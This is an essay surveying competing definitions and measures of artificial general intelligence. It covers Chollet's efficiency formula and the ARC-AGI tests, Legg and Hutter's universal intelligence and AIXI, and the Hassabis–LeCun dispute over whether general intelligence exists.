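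A test designed for people may also not measure the same thing in a machine. A psychologist can learn a lot from asking someone to repeat a string of digits, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. But a text file can reproduce a million digits and do nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates the theory, which psychologists developed before the argument about AI began, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and how much weight to give each one. Strong evidence for the theory in people does not justify those decisions.

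Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this criticism by testing many narrow skills separately instead of inferring them from a few. They also usually treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. They anticipate the broader complaint that their standard is too human, and reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to start from people, but a weaker reason to require a machine to match every part of the human profile.

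*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the ten abilities were listed before anyone scored a machine, so a developer cannot pass by choosing the tasks its system happens to do well. This is an advantage over vaguer definitions. But the paper objects that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step. A system that only answered questions might therefore get full marks.

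The two groups disagree most clearly about tools. Suppose an assistant keeps notes on every conversation and consults them so well that its user never notices a lapse over months of use. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the notes could still be a contortion that hides a lack of memory. The DeepMind group judges a system by what it can accomplish, not how, and would test it together with its built-in tools. They admit that this causes problems. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching and not memory, so the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

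Judging by results seems the better rule, provided the test is long enough. If the notes fail after several weeks, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a test of that length will show it. If they never fail, it is hard to see what the machine lacks, since many people also rely on a diary.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. On this view, a skill is only a product of intelligence. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) summarises Chollet's idea of AGI as a system that learns new skills at least as well as a person does.

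Chollet turned the definition into a formula. For each task on which a system reaches a required level of skill, the core of the formula is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system's training would teach it. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant information it picked up while learning. The formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages this fraction over the different ways of teaching the task, giving more weight to the more likely ones. It multiplies that average by the value placed on the task, and averages the results over all tasks in a chosen range.

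Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, and the game is equally different from what each has practised. Each starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, but one needs 4 units of experience to learn the game and the other needs 99. Adding knowledge and experience gives denominators of 5 and 100, so the first system counts as twenty times as intelligent on this task, even though both play equally well.

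If a developer trained a system on every known task, with the right answer to every question a tester might ask, the system would get full marks on every existing test. But nothing in those tests would go beyond its training, so the top of the fraction would be zero, making its measured intelligence zero too. Its limits would become clear as soon as somebody invented a new task. Real systems lie somewhere between this one and a system that learns everything from a handful of examples, and a high test score alone does not show where.

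Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, because it measures knowledge and difficulty by the length of the shortest computer program that would capture them, and no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. He therefore published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test the same idea more simply.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape or moving every object left until it hits a wall. The solver then sees a new first grid and must draw the second exactly. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar relevant knowledge. The small number of examples limits experience. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so a solver cannot simply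 memorise the answers. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but has harder puzzles.

The third version, from 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the aim, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which is closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency than counting correct answers. The foundation that runs the tests says the games require coping with novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting, which real-world tasks also demand of an AI agent.

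It also records each AI run with the model's written reasoning, so researchers can see where a failed attempt went wrong. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a strategy for every public game and had AI coding tools compare the two models' reasoning with that strategy.

Even so, an ARC-AGI score does not measure Chollet's fraction, because the tests control what a solver sees during the puzzle but not what it saw beforehand. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The model would then solve more of the secret puzzles, but its intelligence, as Chollet defines it, might fall because the experience at the bottom of the fraction would have grown enormously. Changing the format makes this kind of training harder, at least until developers have had time to prepare for the new one.

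It is also unclear how much of the learning measured by the test is the model's own. The harness around a model can keep notes for it or decide what it sees next, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the third version differed widely between two harnesses. Bennett objects more generally that Chollet treats intelligence as a property of software alone, although success also depends on the hardware and on whoever judges the result. The same chess program may play brilliantly on a fast computer but lose on time on a slow one. Bennett would assess software, hardware and surroundings together, and he reserves the term AGI for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

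Learning counts for much less in the ten-ability definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points to on-the-spot reasoning, which includes ARC-style puzzles, and another 10 to storing new memories. A system could therefore score 80% without being able to learn or to handle anything new, and by Chollet's standard it would hardly be intelligent. A newborn baby has almost no skills and would score close to zero on the ten abilities, but it may be among the most efficient learners.

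Which definition is more useful depends on the question. An employer with a fixed set of tasks can ignore how a system acquired its skills. Learning matters more to a forecaster who wants to know whether machines will keep up as work changes. It also matters more to anyone who hopes AI will make discoveries, since nobody can train a system on answers that don't yet exist.

Chollet's fraction has terms for knowledge and experience, but none for time, memory or energy. A machine that spent a thousand years trying every possible rule for one puzzle would therefore score as high as a child who saw the answer in a minute, if both had started with the same knowledge and examples.

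## Universal intelligence and the assumption of unlimited computation

Chollet's fraction descends from an older measure that also has no terms for time or memory, in this case deliberately. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies and any possible machine. Shane Legg is usually credited with the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter was a computer scientist at the Australian National University. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this phrase mathematically and called the result universal intelligence.

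### Scoring an agent in every environment

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

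Legg and Hutter's measure is meant for every kind of agent, including those that don't understand language. So instead of giving the agent instructions, they reward the behaviour they want, as an animal trainer does.

Formally, an agent (written π) is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment (written μ) is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in the same way. Neither rule describes how the agent or environment works internally.

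An agent's score in one environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter then combine the scores from every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program could work out. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones.

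They base this choice on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent that prefers simpler rules does well on average.

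To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short program can print zero repeatedly. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a very high *K*, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. For an environment, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−*K*(μ)).

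An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted scores over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

A simplified example has only three environments. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left of two buttons, and its shortest program is 3 bits long. The second rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time, and its shortest program is 5 bits long. The third is chess, whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Real programs would be much longer. The table gives invented scores for three agents.

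| | Weight | Chess specialist | Simple learner | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate the buttons | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.001** | **0.128** | **0.141** |

The simple learner can't play chess at all, but it scores about 130 times as much as the specialist. The other learner scores higher still because it remembers its own last move, which it needs in order to alternate. Legg and Hutter rank real programs in much the same way. By their measure, Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

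### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years before the measure. At the start, AIXI treats every computable environment as possible and gives each a prior probability based on its weight, 2^(−*K*(μ)). After every observation, it lowers the probability of environments that made the observation unlikely and raises the probability of the others. For each action it could take, it then works out everything that might follow in every environment, assuming it keeps choosing as well as possible, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the coin game, if two heads kept coming up, AIXI would lower the probability that the coins were fair and start guessing 2.

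No machine can do this, because AIXI depends on *K*, and *K* is uncomputable for the same reason as Chollet's formula. Suppose a programmer has found a 50-bit program that prints a certain string. A 40-bit program might print it too, but that program is still running. *K* is at most 40 if the program prints the string and stops, but if it runs for ever, it has no bearing on *K*. No general method can tell which will happen, because such a method would solve the halting problem. The programmer can therefore find shorter programs but can't, in general, confirm that one of them is the shortest.

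AIXI's decisions have the same defect. Hutter notes in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that a program could produce a series of answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody could be sure that it had settled. Even if *K* were known, planning would take too much computation to be practical. With only two actions and two possible responses at each turn, looking twenty turns ahead means considering about a trillion sequences.

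### Why Legg and Hutter left out time and memory

The formula for Υ depends only on which actions an agent takes. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that two agents that act identically must therefore get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and in practice would never act. This is possible because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits however long the agent thinks.

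Some earlier definitions of intelligence included limits. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computation is unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to it, so the definition doesn't need to mention it. If it is avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent.

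Legg and Hutter also argue that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They describe intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal for AI, but treat it as a separate quantity. An agent that learns from little data does score higher on their measure, since one that needs many attempts misses rewards in the meantime.

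The rat example shows that using fewer resources doesn't make an agent more intelligent, but it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant. If the rat took a thousand years over each problem, few people would say it had human-level abilities. A formula that lets the environment wait for the agent still needs limits on computation, because without them it gives slow agents credit for successes they could never achieve in reality.

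This second fault has a fairly simple fix within Legg and Hutter's framework. Each turn could last a fixed time, and an agent still thinking when the turn ended would count as having done nothing. Schaul and colleagues prefer tests of this kind because slow agents naturally do worse wherever delay matters. AIXI would keep the top score, but only if we imagine it completing an uncomputable calculation within a single turn.

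### The giant lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table. For everything a judge might type at any point in the conversation, the table contains a sensible reply that somebody wrote in advance. The machine would pass Turing's imitation game, yet it seems to have no intelligence of its own. The table would be enormous, since a judge typing 1,000 characters on a 30-key keyboard could produce about 10^1,477 different messages. But Block's challenge to purely behavioural tests requires only that such a machine be logically possible, and it applies to universal intelligence, which is also based purely on behaviour.

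An agent that scores very highly can succeed in a huge range of environments. Legg and Hutter are interested in what the machine can achieve, and they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

A lookup table could do very well on the universal intelligence measure. Rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, so turns in the distant future contribute very little to the total. A finite table that copied the choices of AIXI, the best possible agent, for enough turns would therefore come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. However, AIXI cannot be computed, and nobody has a procedure for working out what to write in the table.

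Some critics would change the test to exclude the table. Legg and Hutter report a proposal by the computer scientist David Dowe and a colleague that a machine should also have to hold a compressed representation of its subject, which a list of answers lacks. Adding a realistic memory limit to the definition would also rule out the table as a serious candidate. No real machine could hold 10^1,477 entries, so any machine that passed a long enough test would have to work out many of its answers. Without such a limit, Legg and Hutter's reply is consistent, but they have to accept that a system can be extremely intelligent even if all the thinking was done before it was switched on.

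### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

The AI researcher Pei Wang considers limited knowledge and resources essential to intelligence. In a 1995 definition quoted by Legg and Hutter, he describes intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". For example, a doctor in a crowded emergency department has to decide whom to see first without all the test results or enough time to examine everyone properly. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, always works on the assumption that its knowledge and resources are insufficient. According to Bennett, it draws conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives.

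AIXI does not meet Wang's definition because it never runs short of time or memory. It does meet the requirement of insufficient knowledge, since it begins without knowing which environment it is in. Other definitions also take resources into account. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) equates general intelligence with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which makes efficiency a requirement.

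Legg and Hutter's charge that resource limits are "wrong" seems aimed mainly at Wang, because they suggest that the limits in three other definitions, including Kurzweil's, may be merely superfluous, and they don't say this of Wang's. Wang's definition does have an awkward consequence. If engineers keep adding memory and processors to a system until it has enough for everything it has to do, its answers keep improving, but at some point it stops being intelligent by that definition.

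Wang's view also has some support. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) observe that chess is very easy with infinite resources, and that trying every possibility solves the problem but isn't smart in the intuitive sense. They also argue that several parts of the mind, including attention and memory, exist because resources are scarce. Attention directs limited processing to whatever matters most, and memory keeps useful models of the world so that the mind doesn't have to rebuild them every moment. AIXI needs neither selective attention nor stored models, because it keeps its complete history and goes through all of it again before each action.

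Every real machine has limited resources, so both definitions can apply to the same systems. Legg and Hutter's definition compares systems by how much they achieve, while Wang's compares them by how well they adapt with the resources they have. Bennett argues that an agent that adapts well with scarce resources will also achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That seems plausible for machines anyone might build, and if Bennett is right, Wang's definition loses little by excluding AIXI.

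### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so *K* is only defined relative to a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. For many purposes, the choice hardly matters, because any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program. If that program is 200 bits long, changing computers adds at most 200 bits to any value of *K*, which is trivial for a string with a *K* of a billion bits.

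But universal intelligence uses *K* as an exponent, so a change of 200 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about 10^60. Even a small change in *K* can reverse the ranking of two agents. If the chess environment in the table took 3 bits and the left-button environment took 10, the chess specialist would score 0.125 and the learner with memory would score 0.042.

Legg and Hutter expected this problem to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious it could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always press the left button", and construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but if the agent ever presses right, it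 receives no further reward.

An AIXI that uses this machine will keep pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. The threat may be empty, but AIXI could find that out only by pressing right, and the risk never seems worth taking. Someone who only predicts events doesn't get stuck like this, because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and seeing those errors corrects the beliefs.

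An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when a tester uses another. Any computable rule, even "always press left", can score close to the maximum if the tester picks a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". So an agent with unlimited computation can still perform very badly if it starts with the wrong assumptions about which environments are likely.

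One response is to allow only natural reference machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine, but points out that somebody must then choose the standard. Another response is to make AIXI explore more, so that it eventually presses the other button. This can improve the agent, but the score still depends on the reference machine as much as before.

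Leike and Hutter still think that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, as long as it is understood to be relative to a reference machine. Their result concerns the worst reference machines, which no one would pick by accident. Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. Large differences, such as the gap between a random agent and one that learns, probably hold under most reasonable choices, but small differences between two capable agents may not.

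*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a related objection to the weights. Almost all environments have a *K* above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. An environment of 101 bits has a weight of about 4 × 10^−31. Running a hospital surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could be superb or useless at it and have practically the same universal intelligence. Any weighting of infinitely many environments has to neglect most of them, but a measure of AGI should presumably not neglect the ones people care about.

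### Does the ideal help anyone build a machine?

Another criticism is that AIXI gives engineers nothing they can build. Potapov and colleagues call models like AIXI "not constructive" because they need infinite or practically infinite computation. To interpret a single million-bit image by searching directly for the program that generates it, a system would have to consider far more than 10^100,000 alternatives. Practical systems, by contrast, are efficient but can discover only the kinds of pattern their designers allowed for.

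Hutter replies that an exact theory is often a great step towards solving a problem, even if nobody can compute its answers. He claims to have reduced AI to questions of computation, but admits these are so hard that he may only have moved the problem to a different level. As a precedent, he cites the theory of ideal prediction on which AIXI rests. It is also uncomputable, but scaled-down versions of it led to the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models by how far they compress the data.

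AIXI has had some success as a guide to building programs. Schaul and colleagues report that in 2009 Joel Veness and others built an approximation of it that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The same program learned to handle noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man and some simple mazes reasonably well, with no special knowledge of any of them, though these are very small environments.

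For anything larger, Potapov and colleagues propose starting with a universal agent and adding the shortcuts that make human thought efficient, such as ways of representing a scene or planning in broad steps. The shortcuts should change what the agent tries first but not rule anything out. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, similarly expect any general intelligence with limited resources to combine general principles with structures suited to its particular surroundings. If they are right, the theory of AIXI covers only the general principles. An engineer would have to find the specialized structures elsewhere, which may be most of the work.

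### AIXItl: a computable version

Hutter's own repair was AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It competes only against programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps over each action. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every possible mathematical proof up to a chosen length. It looks for proofs that a program never overrates itself, meaning that the program never claims more future reward than its action can be expected to bring.
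2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than *l* bits.
3. At each turn, it runs all of these programs on the history so far and stops any that are still going after *t* steps. Every program proposes an action and claims an expected reward for it.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim, observes the result and returns to step 3.

The time limit avoids the halting problem, because AIXItl never has to determine whether a program would eventually stop. The proofs are needed because a useless program could otherwise be chosen by claiming an enormous reward. Hutter shows that the reward AIXItl can justify claiming is always at least as high as the reward claimed by any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof.

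AIXItl needs computation of order *t* × 2^*l* for every action, because there are about 2^*l* programs to run. A limit of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, is tiny for a program, but it already allows about 10^301 programs. If each took one second, a billion computers would need about 10^292 seconds to choose one action. The initial search for proofs would usually take even longer. Hutter treats the factor 2^*l* as a constant because it doesn't grow as the agent gets older. This is mathematically valid, but it means that AIXItl, like perfect chess, is computable only in principle.

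His guarantee also has gaps. AIXItl would ignore a program that made excellent decisions but couldn't prove how good they were. It may also switch programs halfway through a plan, which could be as damaging as replacing a chess player in the middle of a game.

Potapov and colleagues add a case that arises only when computation is limited. If two AIXItl agents play rock, paper, scissors many times, the one with more computing power can predict the other's moves and win. Yet a trivial program that chose at random would draw on average against either of them. With limited resources, the best policy may be to make oneself unpredictable, and AIXItl doesn't allow for that.

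### Weighting by efficiency or setting a budget

Another option is to put limits into the measure rather than the agent. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) proposed two measures. "Pragmatic general intelligence" rates how well an agent achieves goals, giving more weight to the goals and environments that matter in practice, which would address the hospital case. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also adjusts for the amount of computation the agent used.

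Schaul and colleagues consider any adjustment of this sort seriously flawed because it favours "hyperactive" agents that act very fast and at random. Suppose the measure divides reward by computation. A thoughtful agent that earns a reward of 0.8 with 1,000 units of computation scores 0.0008, while a random agent that earns 0.05 with one unit scores 0.05. The measure rates the random agent more than sixty times as intelligent, though it fails at nearly everything. Legg and Hutter's rat example also shows that using few resources is not itself a form of intelligence.

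The alternative is to give every agent the same resource budget and measure what each achieves with it. The random agent then gains nothing by finishing early. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe took this approach in 2010 in their "anytime" test, which a tester can stop at any time. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

Schaul and colleagues designed a similar test. They replace *K* with a computable quantity, the length of an environment's description plus the logarithm of its running time. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of description. The tester draws environments at random, favoring simpler ones. In a round of eight, four might get the basic time budget, two twice as much, one four times as much, and one eight times as much.

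Within each budget, the agent decides when to stop practising and start being scored. This allows for very different forms of intelligence. One agent might reason its way to a good policy at once, while another might spend most of its time on trial and error. The score is the average reward per completed attempt rather than the total, which removes another advantage of making many hurried attempts.

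Setting a computation budget means giving up the single ranking of all agents that Legg and Hutter wanted. Imagine that agent A scores 0.6 whether it has a second or an hour for each task, while agent B scores 0.1 with a second and 0.9 with an hour. A would be better for driving a car and B for designing one. Neither is more intelligent at every budget, although a test could average their scores over several budgets to give one number.

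### Generality relative to a budget

In the January preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) takes this to its conclusion, arguing that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, just as "this town is 50 miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. A complete claim has to specify the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how the tester measures performance, and a resource budget with separate limits for computation, memory, the number of examples or attempts, elapsed time and the use of outside tools.

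Majumdar concludes that no system is general for every mix of tasks, and that a very small change in the mix can stop a system from counting as an AGI. For instance, a system that only just reaches a required success rate of 95% will fall below it if the mix includes slightly more of the tasks it fails. He also argues that no computable procedure can decide correctly in every case whether a system is an AGI, for reasons related to the halting problem. This last result matters less in practice, because a tester with a finite list of tasks and a strict time limit can run the system on all of them.

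Majumdar's scheme makes claims about AGI precise, but it doesn't determine which budget to use. A developer could choose a budget so generous that the claim would be precise but of no interest. One sensible choice would be the time and money a person needs for the same task. Surveys of researchers come close to this when they require high-level machine intelligence to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Hassabis's claim that a system could learn anything computable given enough time and memory sets no budget.

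## General in principle, limited in practice: the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun

Hassabis made that claim in December 2025, in a public quarrel with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his job as an AI scientist at Meta. LeCun had said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. His example was chess. Playing it well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, which people do badly because they lack the memory and speed.

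Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But in theory, he wrote, a system with a general architecture could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and foundation models (large AI models with many uses, such as language models) as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented the game, along with science and the 747. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

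LeCun and three co-authors answered in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas. They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, to mean the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They think Hassabis means the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people have neither ability.

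### From Turing machines to general intelligence

Hassabis's argument has four steps:

1. A Turing machine can compute anything computable.
2. Brains and foundation models are approximately Turing machines.
3. They can therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
4. A system that can do this is general.

The first step is true only of some Turing machines. One whose rules add one to a binary number, for example, can do nothing else. A *universal* Turing machine can do what any other Turing machine does, because it reads that machine's rules from its tape and carries them out. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it could run any program given unlimited memory.

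The second step is more doubtful, since no brain or computer has an endless tape. A machine with only 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If it gets no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. A brain has vastly more states, but the number is still finite. The usual solution is to let the person write things down. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, note that researchers generally assume people can compute any computable function "aided by pen and paper, in principle". Goldfeder and colleagues consider even approximate Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact". But a patient person can follow a Turing machine's rules on paper, slowly and with some mistakes, so the second step seems fair for people if the paper counts as part of the system.

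Unlimited paper would not make an ordinary pocket calculator general, because a person would still have to read the paper and decide which button to press next. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory would be Turing complete, because it can store instructions and choose between them according to earlier results. Even a very simple machine can be Turing complete. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with seven internal states and four symbols, so its table needed at most 28 rules. With the right program on its tape, it could compute anything a supercomputer can, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

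Somebody has to write the programs for Minsky's machine, whereas a learner has to work out what to do from experience. A learner that can run every program may still be unable to find the right one.

No single computer program can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Suppose a learning program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before seeing it. A programmer could write a second program that runs the learner on the digits so far and prints the opposite of its prediction as the next digit. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program generates it, but the learner gets every digit wrong. The same method works against any learning program.

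Hassabis could reply that he meant an architecture, and that for each task some version of it would succeed. But that standard is too easy to meet, because one version could start with the answer built in. A better reply is that nobody meets such adversarial sequences in ordinary life. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from "anything computable" to something like "anything of the kinds the world contains", and Turing's work doesn't support the narrower claim. The best evidence for it is the range of things people have learned to do, so Hassabis's remarks about science and the 747 help his case more than his remarks about Turing machines.

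### How many tasks can a brain represent?

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In an interview, LeCun illustrated this with a simple visual task. The input is a million points, each on or off, and the answer is yes or no, depending on whether some pattern is present. He asked how many such tasks there are, and how many of them the visual cortex could compute.

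With three points, there would be 2³ = 8 possible images. A task assigns the answer yes or no to each image, so there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. With a million points, there are 2^1,000,000 images and 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks.

A human brain has very roughly 10^14 connections between neurons. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, a brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. The exponent in this number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of tasks has 301,030 digits. Even if the estimate of bits per brain were a billion times too low, the exponent for brains would have only 25 digits. LeCun is therefore right that brains can represent only a minute fraction of these tasks.

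But the same is true of every physical object. Even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could represent only a minute fraction of them. If people aren't general for this reason, nothing else could be either. LeCun might accept this, since he wants to drop the word, but the count is then not evidence about people in particular.

Nearly all the missing tasks are also ones that nobody could describe. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost all strings of bits are incompressible, like a record of coin tosses. A visual task of LeCun's kind is a string of 2^1,000,000 answers, one for each image, so the shortest description of almost any such task is about as long as the string itself. A book of a million characters, at eight bits each, could describe at most 2^8,000,000 different tasks, far fewer than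 the number of possible brains. So counting gives no reason to think that any task a person could write down is beyond a brain.

Some of those tasks are also out of reach because they take too long. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody can play perfectly. This makes LeCun's chess example stronger than his count. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

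This is good evidence that people perform far below what is possible at some tasks, but weaker evidence that they can't handle a wide range of tasks. Evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for chess, but Carlsen learned it, and no machine could beat a reigning world champion in a match until the late 1990s.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), all algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem of a given type counts equally.

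To see why, suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four cards, which makes 16 possible rules. A learner sees the numbers for three cards and has to guess the fourth. If the first three are all 0, two of the 16 rules fit, and one assigns 0 to the last card while the other assigns 1. If those two rules are equally likely, either guess has a 50% chance of being right. The same holds for every other set of three numbers, so over all 16 rules, a learner that looks for patterns does no better than one that deliberately guesses against them.

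Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a definition of AGI covering every computable task is not feasible. But the theorem depends on giving every rule equal weight. If "all four cards are 0" is nine times as common as "only the last card is 1", a learner that has seen three 0s and guesses a fourth will be right 90% of the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* makes the general point that some learners are better than others if simpler problems get more weight, as they do in AIXI. A preference for simplicity doesn't favour any one class of structured problems, so the theorem does not rule out a general-purpose learner for a structured world.

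The theorem does show that learning needs assumptions. Researchers call these assumptions the learner's *inductive bias*, and how well it learns depends on how well they suit the problems it meets. Hassabis concedes this when he says that a finite system has to specialise around what it is learning. The remaining question, which the theorem can't settle, is how wide a range of useful problems one set of assumptions can cover.

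Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This argument is not decisive, because not every task needs its own share. Somebody who has learned arithmetic can use it in a shop, a kitchen and a laboratory. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that tasks can also compete and make a system worse at each of them.

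Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is an AI that folds both proteins and laundry. They doubt it would match a specialist like AlphaFold at proteins unless it had specialised parts. They may be right, but a system with one part for proteins and another for laundry can still do both, and most definitions of AGI don't specify how a system's parts must be arranged.

Their alternative to AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They don't specify what counts as useful. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly it learns. This is a more demanding goal than most definitions of AGI, so the two sides disagree more about whether to call it general than about what to build.

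They also partly agreed about the technology. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men doubted language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. They differed more over timing. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported that LeCun said in February that AGI was still years away and that no robot could yet do what a cat can. By May, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

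### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

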